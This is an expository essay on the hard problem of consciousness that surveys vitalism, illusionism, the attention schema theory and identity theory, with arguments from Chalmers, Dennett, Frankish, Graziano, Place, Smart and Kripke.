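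She also objected to calling the other problems easy. People's signatures are recognisably the same whether they write with a hand, a foot or a pen in the mouth, even though they use different muscles and may never have practised. Nobody knew how the brain represents a signature in a way that makes this possible. Churchland asked how anyone could know what will remain unexplained once scientists understand movement, attention and memory, when they don't understand them yet. She compared the split between easy and hard problems to medieval physicists' division between motion below the moon, which they thought they could explain, and motion above it, which they thought they could not.

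Churchland's charge works well against people who cannot imagine a solution. It works less well against Chalmers, whose premise is that any physical explanation, however good, will be about structure and function. He would say the same even if neuroscience were finished. Churchland's better reply is that he has ruled out by definition a theory that might be true, namely that attention and short-term memory are part of what consciousness is. She thinks only research can settle this. Her evidence is that people often miss a stimulus until they attend to it, but this shows only that attention and awareness tend to go together, which Chalmers can accept.

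### What happened to vitalism

In 1891 the German embryologist Hans Driesch took sea urchin embryos that had divided once and shook the two cells apart. He expected each cell to grow into half a larva, but he got small, complete larvae. Nobody can cut a machine in half and get two working machines, and Driesch eventually concluded that something beyond physics and chemistry must direct an embryo's growth. Other biologists doubted that matter on its own could repair itself or reproduce. Even the chemistry of life seemed special, and Louis Pasteur held that fermentation required living cells.

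Biochemists and geneticists dealt with these doubts one at a time. In 1897 Eduard Buchner ground up yeast and found that the juice, which contained no living cells, still turned sugar into alcohol. Chemists later identified the enzymes responsible. The structure of DNA, which James Watson and Francis Crick worked out in 1953, suggested how cells copy hereditary information. Later work explained Driesch's larvae. Each of the two cells carries a full set of genes, and signals between cells help determine which genes each one uses, so a cell that loses its neighbour can still build a whole animal.

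No single experiment showed that there was no life force. In *Facing Backwards on the Problem of Consciousness* (1996), Dennett points out that the vitalists had at least wanted to explain things anyone could observe, such as metabolism and self-repair, and that vitalism failed once biologists had explained them without a life force. He then imagines a vitalist who calls reproduction, growth and self-repair the easy problems of life, and says he can still imagine something that does all of them without being alive. Dennett thinks one can only tell him, patiently, that he has imagined wrongly. Chalmers asks what makes the brain's functions come with experience, and Dennett thinks he needs to explain why asking this is not the same mistake.

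In *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness* (1997), Chalmers replies that Dennett had to invent his vitalist because real vitalists asked how a mere physical system could perform such complex functions, not why those functions were accompanied by life. With consciousness, he says, the question about experience arises even for people who don't doubt that mechanisms can perform the functions. Similarly, he argues that someone who complains that physics leaves something out of its account of light is probably thinking of what it is like to see light. Physicists could leave that experience for a later theory of consciousness, but the people working on that theory cannot put it off again.

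Dennett says that doubts about the functions remain. He is impressed by features of his own consciousness such as the way the memory of a death can move him to tears and the fact that he can keep only a few things in mind at once. He thinks that if he set aside all such abilities and reactions, nothing would be left to wonder about. Chalmers finds other things far more obvious in his own mind, such as the visual field itself and the experience of emotion. He adds that in informal surveys most people, even at Dennett's own university, think that something more than functions needs explaining. The optimists already know that the question seems open to most people, but they think this appearance is misleading, and a survey cannot show whether they are right.

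Optimists can also argue that the further question about life once seemed open to people, whatever the leading vitalists wrote. Churchland's high school biology teacher, a vitalist, told his class that he could not imagine how life itself could emerge from bits of protein, fat and sugar. This sounds much like Dennett's imaginary vitalist. But the teacher may have meant only that he could not see how such molecules could grow and reproduce, in which case he was worrying about functions.

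Chalmers seems to be right about the history, since Driesch's argument was about what a machine could do. The history of ideas about the mind is also awkward for the optimists. Descartes argued in 1637 that no machine could arrange words flexibly enough to answer whatever anyone said to it. Doubts of that kind have largely faded, as doubts about growth did, but the puzzle about experience has not. Still, the vitalists included able scientists who misjudged what a physical explanation could cover before they had one. Neuroscientists do not yet have a complete explanation of the brain's functions, so people could be making a similar misjudgement about consciousness.

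### Seth's real problem and the truce

The neuroscientist Anil Seth has a more moderate proposal. He recommends working on what he calls the real problem, which is to explain, predict and control the features of experience in terms of processes in the brain and body. Researchers who take this approach begin with what experiences are like, which the easy problems leave out, but do not try to say why there are experiences at all. Nautilus' *What's So Hard About Understanding Consciousness?* presents Seth and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio as believing that the hard problem is not so hard after all, which makes Seth's position sound less cautious than it is.

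For example, a tomato on a table looks like a solid object with a back, even though only its front is in view. Seth thinks this is because the brain predicts how its visual signals would change if the viewer moved around the tomato or picked it up. If he is right, colours should not seem solid in this way when the brain makes no such predictions about them. Seth thinks this is why people with synaesthesia who see colours when they read letters don't usually mistake the colours for real objects.

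This is more than a correlate, because it gives a reason why the experience has one feature and not another. Like the optimists, Seth takes encouragement from biology, where researchers explained the properties of living things one by one and life gradually came to seem less mysterious. He hopes the hard problem may dissolve in the same way, but he doesn't need it to. Chalmers could accept everything Seth finds, since he already thinks neuroscientists can explain the structure of experience. So the real problem is a good guide to research but gives Chalmers little reason to change his mind. McKilliam, in *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science*, would also set aside whether a theory can fully dispel the sense of mystery, because scientists may lack a reliable way of finding the right theory in the first place.

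Many researchers accept a division of labor in which scientists look for the correlates of consciousness and philosophers work on the hard problem. Dennett (2018), in *Facing up to the hard question of consciousness*, thinks this arrangement helps keep the hard problem alive. Researchers trace the processes that deliver information "to consciousness" and then stop, but he wants them to keep asking what happens next. In the driver's case, that means following the signal past ignition to everything it leads her to do, including her remark that the red looks a certain way to her.

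Klein and Barron (2020), in *How experimental neuroscientists can fix the hard problem of consciousness*, reject the truce for a different reason. They argue that, for a materialist, the hard problem is a demand to explain why brain and experience are related in this way rather than another. Scientists often answer such questions by changing one thing and seeing what else changes. Klein and Barron want experimenters to go beyond testing whether changes to the brain change experience, and to look for interventions that change how experience depends on the brain.

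Such experiments might well explain why a brain process comes with one experience rather than another, but it is harder to see how they could explain why it comes with any experience at all. The obvious test would be to remove the experience while leaving every function in place. The volunteer would then go on giving the same reports, as in Chalmers's thought experiment about the switch.

### Whether broadcast leaves a question open

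Even a complete explanation of broadcast might not cover all experience. When Godfrey-Smith was reading Dehaene's book under a rattling ceiling fan, it seemed to him that he could take in a word and the rattle together, with the fan in the background. Dehaene holds that people never consciously process two unrelated items at exactly the same moment. Godfrey-Smith also mentions hermit crabs, which leave their shells after slight electric shocks but put up with larger ones when the shell is good. He suspects that being shocked feels bad to a crab, whether or not it has anything like a workspace. He thinks feeling may have some other role in processing information, in which case biologists still have to explain it, and he doesn't conclude that it is non-physical.

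Block's objection would apply even if the workspace accounted for every experience. He thinks the theory could at most help neuroscientists explain how information gets broadcast. They would still have to explain why broadcasting it, in neurons or in silicon, makes it conscious. He invents a theory on which thoughts about thoughts about thoughts are conscious whenever the number of layers is prime. People would ask why prime numbers should matter, but the theory would have created that puzzle, and he suspects that workspace theorists have created a similar one. Block himself thinks that consciousness is a biological state of the brain and that broadcasting is one of its effects. The masking results don't rule this out, since the late wave could be one of the effects of seeing the digit.

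Dehaene would say that Block has mistaken one thing for two. Chalmers distinguishes two ways to hold that experience is nothing more than broadcast. The first is that experience turns out to be broadcast, as heat turned out to be the motion of molecules. This concedes that the ideas of experience and broadcast are different and that it made sense to ask how they are connected. The second is that there was never a separate question, and that anyone who fully understands what the brain does already understands everything about consciousness. Dehaene's sentence about global availability fits either position, but his prediction that the hard problem will disappear as vitalism did seems to need the second.

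Nobody who knows how a cell feeds, repairs itself and divides still asks why it is also alive, and Dehaene expects people to stop asking the question about broadcast too. At present the two questions seem different, because the driver identified the look of the red light by seeing it, not by what it does, and she could wonder about it without having heard of ignition. Churchland would say that nobody can know whether the question will still seem open until neuroscientists have the full explanation. Chalmers thinks he can know now, because the full explanation would only describe more of what the brain does.

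## The view that experience as philosophers describe it is an illusion

Dennett wanted neuroscientists to follow the signal through the driver's brain until they could explain her remark that the red looks a certain way to her. Illusionists think that explaining the remark, and her conviction that it is true, would solve the problem of consciousness. On their view, nothing in her has the quality she seems to be talking about.

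### What illusionists deny

The philosopher Keith Frankish introduces the view in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (2016) by comparing experience to psychokinesis. If someone seemed to move objects by thought alone, scientists could accept that the power was real and revise physics to make room for it. They could also accept it but explain it by known forces such as electromagnetism, or they could deny it and try to find out how the trick works. Chalmers takes the first approach to experience, and most physicalists take the second. Illusionists take the third, denying that experience as philosophers describe it exists and trying to explain why it seems to.

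Dennett argued mainly against qualia as philosophers have often described them, as ineffable, intrinsic, private and immediately known. If the look of the red light had these properties, the driver could not convey it to someone who had never seen colours, and it would be the same whatever it led her to think or do. Nobody else could observe it, and she could not be wrong about it.

In *Not Disillusioned*, Frankish (2016) retells an argument of Dennett's that uses change blindness. People can fail to notice that the colours in a picture keep changing if something else flashes up briefly between the versions. Dennett asked believers in qualia what happens to their qualia before they notice the change. If their qualia were changing all along, they are not authorities on their qualia, which might be changing all the time. If their qualia changed only when they noticed, the qualia start to look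 like products of their judgement. And if they don't know, it is hard to see what could settle the matter.

However, a realist, who thinks that experiences do have felt qualities, can take the first option. She has to admit that people can be wrong about their qualia, but that doesn't mean qualia don't exist. Frankish calls this weak illusionism, the view that felt qualities are real but lack some of the features that philosophers have ascribed to them. He defends strong illusionism, the view that there are no felt qualities, and he cannot see what would be left of a felt quality that was not private, intrinsic or ineffable. Chalmers (2018), in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, agrees that only the strong version could dissolve the hard problem. The problem arises as soon as there is something it is like to see red, whether or not that something is private.

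Strong illusionists still accept that people see things, get hurt and talk about it. When the driver burns her hand, her brain registers the damage, she hates what is happening and wants it to stop, and she says so. Illusionists think she is aware of real states of her brain, but that introspection, her awareness of her own mental states, gives her a distorted picture of them. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey compares this to an ungainly object built by Richard Gregory, which from exactly the right angle looks like a solid triangle that could not exist in three dimensions.

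Illusionists and functionalists disagree about whether the feeling of pain exists. Functionalists define pain as the state that injuries cause and that makes people pull away and complain. They conclude that the feeling of pain exists, because people have states that play this role. Illusionists can agree with them about all of those states, but they think that people who talk about how pain feels mean something more than a role, and that there is no such thing. Chalmers thinks that functionalists about experience are really strong illusionists, because the ordinary concept of experience is not a concept of a role. If so, much of their dispute with illusionists is about what people mean by "feel".

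### The meta-problem

Illusionists must explain why people are so sure that they have felt qualities. Chalmers proposes a more neutral version of this task, which is to explain why people think that consciousness poses a hard problem. He calls this the meta-problem of consciousness. Saying "I can't see how consciousness could be physical" is behaviour, and some mechanism in the brain presumably produces it. So by his own classification the meta-problem is one of the easy problems, and psychologists and neuroscientists can work on it with their ordinary methods, except that the explanation must not mention consciousness, since that would assume what is in dispute.

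Researchers don't yet know how many people have the intuitions that need explaining. Chalmers cites a study in which people judged that phenomena tied to subjective experience were relatively hard for science to explain. In a survey of professional philosophers, only 16 per cent judged zombies inconceivable, but philosophers may not be typical.

Several easy answers to the meta-problem fail. The philosopher David Armstrong pointed to a stage illusion in which a cloth hides a woman's head and the audience sees her as headless. He thought that people similarly fail to perceive that their experiences are brain processes, and come to believe they perceive that their experiences are not brain processes. Chalmers objects that failing to perceive something doesn't usually make it seem absent. For example, a person whose head is hidden behind someone else's does not look headless. People also know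 what they believe without knowing how their brains store it, yet hardly anyone finds the belief that Paris is in France mysterious in the way that pain is. A good answer has to explain this difference.

He finds a comparison with colour more promising. The visual system has to keep track of which surfaces reflect light in similar ways, but it has no access to the physics, so it represents surfaces as having simple qualities such as red. Perhaps the brain keeps track of its own states in the same way, by representing them as having simple qualities. But the comparison does not explain why most people readily accept that objects lack the colours they seem to have, while very few will accept that their pains lack the feel they seem to have.

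### Attention schema theory

In *Illusionism Big and Small*, Michael Graziano (2024) says his attention schema theory is the only openly illusionist theory he knows of in cognitive neuroscience. The theory starts from attention, which strengthens the driver's signals about the traffic light and weakens those about the shop sign.

Graziano proposes that the brain controls its attention using a model of it, the attention schema, similar to the rough model it uses to control the arm. The arm model helps the brain keep track of where the arm is. With her eyes closed, the driver can say that her arm is raised and bends in the middle, but she cannot say anything about its blood vessels, because the model leaves them out. The model can also be wrong, as when people who have lost an arm still feel it there.

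This model would also leave out the mechanism, because the brain can keep track of what it is attending to without information about neurons or synapses. So, according to Graziano, the model represents the driver's attention to the light as something much simpler, a mind that has no physical parts and vividly takes possession of a thing.

The systems for thought and speech then draw on the model. The driver's visual system supplies the information that the light is red, so she can say that it is. The attention schema supplies the information that she has an inner experience of the red, so she can say that too. She did not arrive at this belief by reasoning, and it is hard to argue her out of it, because the model works as automatically as the model of her arm.

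Graziano thinks that the model is a model of attention mainly because attention and reported awareness nearly always go together. Drivers who say they were not conscious of a road sign had almost certainly paid it no attention. But experimenters have managed, with difficulty, to draw people's attention to things they are unaware of. Webb and Graziano (2015), in *The attention schema theory*, treat such cases as errors in the model. They predict that people will control their attention less well when they are unaware of what they are attending to, just as a person with an anaesthetised arm can still move it, but clumsily. This is a real prediction, though a workspace theorist might expect much the same, because on that theory only broadcast information is available for flexible control.

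Other researchers have built attention schemas into artificial neural networks. In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, Farrell and Ziman (2024), working with Graziano, studied agents that used transformer attention, which gives some of a network's inputs more weight than others. Agents with an added model of their own attention categorized other agents' attention more accurately, and their own attention became easier for others to categorize. Pairs of agents that had to predict each other to paint a scene together also did better with this model. The researchers found that extra complexity in the network did not account for the gains. Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023) had earlier reported similar preliminary results in *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*. In their experiments, agents that used the schema as a recurrent internal control performed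 best.

These experiments support the claim that a model of attention is useful, especially for cooperation. They don't show that human brains contain one. They also didn't test whether having such a model leads to insisting that one has an inner, non-physical experience, which is the step that matters most to illusionists. Chalmers complained that Graziano's earlier work said little about why the model should represent awareness as non-physical. Graziano's answer is that the model leaves out physical details. But the brain's model of the arm leaves out bones, and people don't conclude that their arms are non-physical. The difference may be that people can also look at their arms, whereas they have no everyday way of checking their introspections about their minds.

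### Big and small illusions

Graziano dislikes the suggestion that consciousness is simply a mistake. He imagines someone who photographs a house and copies the picture repeatedly until it is a black-and-white smudge. It would be silly to look for a real house three inches tall with blurred edges, but it would also be wrong to conclude that there was no house. He distinguishes hard illusionism, the view that the brain's model of experience corresponds to nothing, from a subtler kind, the view that the model is a distorted version of something real. He thinks the hard kind is unlikely because evolution probably would not have led brains to waste energy modelling nothing, and because people everywhere seem to have much the same model. He prefers the word "caricature" for the subtler kind.

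He also argues that every theory of consciousness needs some illusionism of the subtler kind. All of the brain's models are simplified, so its model of consciousness must be too. A workspace theorist, for example, could say that people claim to have experiences because the brain has a crude model of its own workspace.

This makes illusionism sound milder than it is. Nearly any realist would accept that the brain simplifies, and accepting this does nothing to solve the hard problem. Graziano's own theory goes much further, because it says the caricature depicts attention, a process he describes entirely in terms of signals and their effects. Strong illusionists also think that introspection distorts something real in the brain, so Frankish's view is not the hard illusionism that Graziano rejects. In *Sentientism Still Under Threat*, Kammerer (2024) lists Graziano among those whose weak illusionism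 differs from the strong kind only in wording.

### Whether the illusion would be an experience

Many people think the view refutes itself. Gomez-Marin and Arnau write in *The False Problem of Consciousness* that an illusion is itself a mode of consciousness, which they call a "fatal caveat" to the view. The philosopher John Searle argued that if it seems to him exactly as if he is having conscious experiences, then he is having them. By this reasoning, a pain that seems to hurt does hurt, even though a straight stick can look bent in water.

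Frankish replies that this depends on what "seems" means. If it means having a feeling, an illusion of feeling does require a feeling. But illusionists mean that the brain represents itself as having a feeling, and a representation can be false. Chalmers, who rejects illusionism, accepts this reply. He points out that people tend to think they see the whole visual field in detail, which they don't. They can make this false judgement about their experience without experiencing detail at the edges.

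So the view is consistent, but illusionists still have to explain how the brain could represent a feeling that nothing has ever had, and why the view is so hard to take seriously. Kammerer suggests that people think of an illusion as affecting them in the same way as a correct perception would, so an illusion of experience sounds like another experience. Chalmers observes that this can't be the full explanation, because people are just as unwilling to believe that they have no experiences when the claim doesn't mention illusions.

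### Whether explaining the belief is enough

Chalmers's own objection is much simpler. He argues that people sometimes feel pain, but if strong illusionism is true, nobody does, at least in the sense that seems obvious to everyone, so strong illusionism is false. An illusionist can answer that the theory predicts that people will find it obvious that they feel pain. Chalmers agrees that it does, but says the evidence against illusionism is the pain itself, not his finding it obvious. Schurger and Graziano likewise concede that the attention schema theory does not explain qualia themselves.

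Frankish argues that the pain itself can be evidence that no theory could overturn only if people have access to it that rules out error. Chalmers believes they do, and calls this access acquaintance. But the driver can think or talk about her pain only if her brain represents it, and her brain could misrepresent it. Frankish thinks that even if acquaintance gives her certainty, she could never pass that certainty on to anyone or use it in her own reasoning.

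No experiment could easily decide between illusionists and their opponents, because both expect the same reports and the same brain activity. The choice depends on whether one is more confident that pain feels like something or that introspection might be radically wrong. Most people are far more confident that pain feels like something, but illusionists expect that too.

Balog (2023), in *The Abolition of Phenomena*, adds the worry that illusionism undermines the moral concerns of people who hold it. If nobody feels pain, it is harder to say what is wrong with torture. Illusionists don't deny that the victim desperately wants the torture to stop, and they can point to that wish to explain why it is wrong. Whether that is enough depends on why suffering matters. Even if the worry is justified, it would not make illusionism false.

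### The debunking argument

Illusionists have an argument that does not rely on the details of any theory of the brain. People who think they can explain belief in UFOs by weather balloons and wishful thinking usually take this as a reason to doubt that there are any UFOs. Applied to consciousness, the argument runs:

- There is a correct explanation of people's beliefs about consciousness that is independent of consciousness.
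- If there is such an explanation, those beliefs are not justified.
- So people's beliefs about consciousness are not justified.

The argument is particularly awkward for Chalmers because of his zombies. The driver's zombie twin says, with as much conviction as the driver, that the red looks a certain way to her, and she is wrong. The same brain processes produce the driver's words. If those processes would have led the driver to say this whether or not she had any experience, it is hard to see how her saying it could be a reason to believe it.

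Graziano points out that nobody can introspect the complex pattern of blood flow in their brain, because the brain doesn't turn it into information that the systems for thought and speech can use. For people to talk about an experience because they have it, the experience would have to affect their neurons. He thinks most theories of consciousness try to explain how neurons produce experience but neglect how experience affects neurons.

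Chalmers has several replies. One is that the driver's experience is part of what makes up her belief about it, so she and her twin don't have the same belief even though they use the same words. Another is that acquaintance with her experience justifies her belief, whatever caused it. Both replies assume that she has the experience, so they are unlikely to persuade an illusionist.

His best reply is that an explanation might not mention experience and still not be "independent" of it. A physicist could explain someone's belief that there is a table in the room by describing atoms, light and nerve cells, without mentioning tables. That is no reason to doubt that the table exists, because some of those atoms make up the table. Similarly, an explanation of the driver's words might describe processes in which experience is a cause, without mentioning experience. Chalmers is attracted to a view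 of this kind, on which experience carries out the processes that neuroscientists describe by their structure.

He admits that some discomfort remains, because if the same structure could have existed without experience, it still seems lucky that what people say about their experiences is true. Pautz (2020), in *Consciousness and Coincidence*, questions how Chalmers formulates this problem and develops another version. Frankish (2019) asks what could justify confidence in consciousness once scientists have explained away all people's intuitions about it, and thinks any answer would need very extravagant metaphysics.

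The luck depends on assuming that the brain processes and the experience could occur without each other, which an identity theorist denies. If the driver's experience is one of the processes that lead her to speak, then a neuroscientist who explains her words by that process has explained them by her experience, whether or not he calls it that.

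## The view that experience simply is a brain process

Identity theorists hold that the driver's experience of red is itself a process in her brain. If they are right, neuroscientists who found that process would have found the experience, rather than something that produces or accompanies it.

The modern version of this view dates from the 1950s, when many philosophers were behaviourists and took talk about the mind to be talk about behaviour. In *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956), U. T. Place accepted that to know or want something is, roughly, to be disposed to behave in certain ways. But he could not see how to treat pains or after-images this way. He assumed that they were inner processes, and asked whether this committed him to dualism.

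### The table and the packing case

The obvious objection to calling pain a brain process is that "pain" does not mean "brain process". People can describe their pains without knowing that they have brains, and someone who said that a man was in pain while nothing was going on in his brain would not be contradicting himself. Place accepted these points but replied that "is" has more than one use. It gives a definition in "a square is an equilateral rectangle", but in "his table is an old packing case" it states what the table is made of, which we could learn only by looking. The words "table" and "packing case" have unconnected meanings but here refer to the same object.

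Place thought that "consciousness is a process in the brain" was like the sentence about the table. His closest comparison was with lightning. Scientists discovered that lightning is a motion of electric charges, and nobody could have learned this by thinking about what "lightning" means.

Place then asked how anyone could tell that two sets of observations are of one thing. Correlation is not enough, because the tides vary with the moon's position and nobody concludes that the tides are the moon. Sometimes an observer can check by moving closer, as when someone walks into a cloud and finds herself surrounded by droplets. But no one can examine a pain so closely that she starts to see nerve impulses. Place answered that we treat the two sets as observations of one thing when the scientific account explains the everyday observations. In lightning, for example, moving charges give off the light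 that makes people report a flash. So to establish that experiences are brain processes, researchers would have to use what happens in people's brains to explain what they report about their experiences.

This test is too easy to pass. Even Chalmers, a dualist, expects neuroscientists to explain every report. Signals in the driver's optic nerve also help explain why she reports red, but hardly anyone thinks her experience is in her optic nerve.

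Place was more persuasive about a worry raised by the physiologist Charles Sherrington, who could trace sunlight into the eye and on to the cortex but could not understand how the next step could be the experience of a bright disc in a domed sky. Place thought that people who worry about this imagine an inner cinema screen. If a woman reports a green after-image when nothing in front of her or in her brain is green, the green seems to have to exist somewhere non-physical. Place called this reasoning the phenomenological fallacy. He held that an experience of green does not have to be green, and that the woman is only saying she is having the sort of experience she normally has when she looks at a green patch of light.

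In *Sensations and Brain Processes*, the philosopher J. J. C. Smart (1959) replied to an objection to the view that experiences are brain processes, though he was not confident that he had met it. The morning star is the evening star, but people identified it in two ways, by its appearance in the morning and by its appearance in the evening. If a pain is a brain process, people must also identify it in two ways, and one of them seems to involve a painful quality that physiologists never mention. Smart answered that reports of experience are "topic-neutral". Someone who reports an orange after-image means roughly that something is going on in her like what goes on when she really sees an orange. She leaves open what that something is, just as a person who says "someone is in the room" may be talking about the doctor without knowing it.

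This works only if people can notice that two of their states are alike without being able to say how. Smart was not sure they can. The driver also seems to know more about how red looks than just that her experience now resembles her earlier experiences of red.

### Why an identity needs no explanation

Smart wrote that "you cannot correlate something with itself." A detective can link a burglar to a set of footprints, but there is no further link to find between Bill Sikes and the burglar if Sikes is the burglar. If pain is the firing of C-fibres, there are no laws connecting the two. Smart counted this as an advantage, because a basic law about an arrangement of billions of neurons would be unlike anything else in science. He expected physicists to find new basic laws, but about simple things such as particles.

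Identity theorists use the same reasoning to answer the hard problem. Once people know that water is H2O, they do not ask why water is found wherever H2O is. They can still ask how chemists found this out, or why H2O is liquid at room temperature, but it makes no sense to ask why a thing accompanies itself. So if pain is the firing of C-fibres, it makes no sense to ask why pain accompanies the firing.

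People still ask how pain is connected to the brain process. In *What Exactly is the Explanatory Gap*, the philosopher David Papineau argues that they ask only because they are intuitively convinced that dualism is true. He thinks that people who say pain is the firing of C-fibres often still picture two things, and then want to know what connects them.

Identities may need no explanation, but people need a reason to believe them, and Smart did not think neuroscience could supply all of it. Whether experiences are processes in the brain or in the heart is an empirical question, and the evidence overwhelmingly favours the brain. But Smart thought no conceivable experiment could decide between his view and epiphenomenalism, the view that brain processes cause experiences, which have no physical effects. He compared this dispute to the one between geologists and the nineteenth-century naturalist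 Philip Gosse, who held that God created the earth around 4000 BC with the fossils already in the rocks. No fossil could refute Gosse's theory, but geologists ignore it because it would leave them with millions of unexplained facts. Smart rejected dualism for the same reason.

So neuroscientists can say which brain process is the best candidate for being a given experience, but the claim that the two are identical rests on simplicity. Simplicity is a respectable reason to choose a theory, and scientists often rely on it. But it supports the identity only if nothing shows that the experience and the process are different things, and Saul Kripke thought he had an argument that they are.

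### Kripke's objection

Place and Smart assumed that the identities they proposed between experiences and brain processes were contingent, meaning that they were true but could have been false. In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke (1980) argued that this was a mistake. Benjamin Franklin was the inventor of bifocals, and that could have been false, but only because "the inventor of bifocals" is a description that could have fitted someone else. The name "Franklin" refers to the same man even when we talk about a situation in which he invented nothing. Kripke called such an expression a rigid designator. A true identity between two rigid designators could not have been false, because both refer to one thing, and that thing could not have failed to be itself.

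Kripke took "heat", "molecular motion", "pain" and "C-fibre stimulation" all to be rigid. His argument then goes as follows:

- If pain is the stimulation of C-fibres, neither could possibly occur without the other.
- It seems possible for C-fibres to be active without any pain, and for there to be pain without active C-fibres.
- So an identity theorist must show that this apparent possibility is an illusion.
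- The usual way of showing this, which works for heat, does not work for pain.

It also seems that heat could have turned out to be something other than molecular motion. Kripke explained why this seems possible when it is not. People identify heat by the sensation it gives them, and the link between heat and that sensation could have been different. Creatures with different nerves might have felt nothing when molecules moved fast near them and got the sensation from something else. Someone who thinks she is imagining heat without molecular motion is really imagining the sensation of heat without heat, which is possible even though heat is molecular motion.

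Now suppose that she imagines active C-fibres without pain. To explain this away in the same manner, an identity theorist would have to say that she is really imagining active C-fibres that do not feel like pain. But if nothing feels like pain, there is no pain, so she has imagined the situation that was supposed to be impossible. The same kind of explanation fails if she imagines pain without active C-fibres. A person can have the sensation of heat when there is no heat, because the sensation is only the means of detecting heat, but anyone who has the sensation of pain is in pain, because pain is that sensation.

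Kripke imagines God creating the world. God only has to make molecules move to create heat, and making creatures who feel it is a separate step. But creating pain seems to require more than activating C-fibres, because creatures might have felt that activity as a tickle.

Some identity theorists replied that a brain process is a pain only because of what it happens to cause, so the same process could have occurred without being a pain. Kripke found this absurd because it would mean that the very pain a person now has could have existed without being a pain, or even a mental state.

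He said the failure of the usual moves is "no proof that no moves are available", though he thought it told heavily against the usual forms of materialism. Like the zombie argument, his case relies on our sense of what is possible, so an identity theorist could answer it by explaining why what he describes would seem possible even if it weren't.

### Two ways of thinking about pain

The best-known answer is that the illusion comes from how people think about experiences. When the driver burns her hand, she can attend to the feeling and think of it as "this", and later remember or imagine it. Philosophers call a concept formed in this way a phenomenal concept. She can also acquire a concept of C-fibres by reading a textbook. If the identity theory is true, both concepts refer to the same thing, but she could not discover that by reflection, since neither concept would lead her to the other.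 She could therefore imagine the pain without the C-fibres whether or not they are identical.

This avoids Kripke's objection because its defenders can agree that whatever feels like pain is pain.

Papineau gave a more detailed account in *Thinking about Consciousness* (2002). He proposed that people form phenomenal concepts with the structure "the experience: ...", and fill the gap with the experience itself or an imagined copy of it. This is a little like mentioning a word by saying it. It may explain why the textbook seems to leave something out. When the driver thinks about her pain using a phenomenal concept, she has the pain, or a faint version of it, in mind. Reading about C-fibres doesn't have this effect, but a description can be about pain without causing any.

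Foerster, who defends the reply in a thesis, says the gap comes from something special about our concepts of consciousness, not from anything special about consciousness itself. He argues that any argument that succeeds in showing there is a gap also supports this reply.

Chalmers (2006), in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, answered with a dilemma. Suppose that people have a psychological feature, C, that is meant to explain why they face a gap. If we can conceive of a physical duplicate of a person that lacks C, then the physical facts leave C unexplained, and there is still a gap, now about C. If we cannot, then zombies have C as well. But zombies, unlike us, do not know what pain is like, so C cannot explain our situation.

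A physicalist's best option is probably to say that zombies would have C. C would then be some arrangement of attention, memory and imagination, which neuroscientists could hope to explain. It would lead zombies, like us, to say that no account of C-fibres captures how pain feels. Chalmers will object that we are right and the zombies are wrong. But he would be assuming that a physical duplicate could lack what we have, which identity theorists deny.

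Neither side can get much further without assuming what the other denies. Still, the reply weakens Kripke's argument. If people would find it easy to imagine pain without C-fibres even if the two were identical, then the ease of imagining it is not much evidence that they are distinct, though it is no evidence for the identity either.

### Whether water is a fair comparison

Identity theorists rely heavily on comparing the identity of experience and brain processes to that of water and H2O. Their opponents think the comparison fails because chemists did not simply declare that water and H2O were the same. They argue that someone who knew all the physical facts could work out that water is H2O, but not that pain is any particular brain process.

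Suppose a chemist has explained why a large collection of H2O molecules turns to vapour at 100 degrees Celsius. To conclude that she has explained why water boils, she also needs to know that water is H2O. The dispute is about how she comes to know this.

Chalmers and Jackson (2001), in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, say that she can get it from the rest of the physical story, together with her grasp of the concept of water. If someone tells her where the H2O molecules are, how they behave and how large clusters of them look, she can tell that they are water. They state the general claim as

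PQTI → M

where M is an ordinary truth, such as that water covers much of the planet, and the arrow means that anyone who understood both sides could know that M is true if PQTI is, without further evidence. P stands for all the truths of microphysics. T adds that there is nothing else in the world beyond what the other truths require, since physics alone doesn't rule out angels. I is a "you are here" marker. If some distant planet had a liquid that looked like water but was made of something else, the chemist would need to know which planet she was on. Q stands for all the truths about what everyone's experiences are like, because she may be unable to tell whether a thing is red or hot without knowing what experiences it causes.

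Including Q lets Chalmers and Jackson stay neutral about whether the truths about experience follow from physics. If those truths do not, but all other truths follow from physics and Q together, then there is a special gap for consciousness and no similar gap for water.

They do not claim that the chemist needs a definition of water, since people can apply a concept without defining it. They illustrate this with a famous kind of example about knowledge. Smith has good reason to believe that Jones owns a Ford, and he infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones has no Ford, but by chance Brown is in Barcelona. Most readers can see at once that Smith did not know this, although after forty years of trying, philosophers had not generally agreed on a definition of knowledge.

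Block and Stalnaker (1999) had taken the opposite view in *Conceptual Analysis, Dualism, and the Explanatory Gap*. As Chalmers and Jackson report their position, truths about water and life do not follow from microphysics in this way, yet scientists have explained both physically. Block thinks the reason to accept an identity is that it lets us explain things we otherwise could not. A chemist who refused to identify water with H2O would have to treat them as two things in the same glass that boil at the same temperature, and she could not explain why they do. By this standard, a neuroscientist who found a brain process that matched pain in every respect could identify the two without deriving one from the other.

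Block and Stalnaker may be right about how chemists reason, but their argument does not remove a difference between the cases of water and pain. A chemist who knows everything about the H2O in the lake has no serious doubt left about whether it is water, while a neuroscientist could know everything about C-fibres and still wonder whether their firing is pain. Papineau would say that this doubt is just the dualist intuition again. He may be right, but then the case for identifying pain with a brain process depends mostly on his diagnosis of the intuition and very little on the comparison with water. Polger, who thinks that Chalmers and Jackson fail to show that reduction requires conceptual analysis, complains that philosophers still disagree about what their arguments are.

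Block himself does not think that adopting an identity would end the puzzlement. He compares people today with a Greek philosopher before Socrates, who could not have understood how heat could be a kind of motion because he had no concept of kinetic energy. In a short piece for Edge, he says that nobody knows how to close the gap, but he expects conceptual advances made in connection with neuroscience to close it eventually. He thinks there is something about the identity we do not yet understand, whereas Papineau, another identity theorist, thinks we only have to get used to it.

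### Which process it is

Even if the identity theorists are right, they still have to say which brain process an experience is. Smart admitted in 1959 that nobody knew what distinguished the brain processes that are experiences from the rest.

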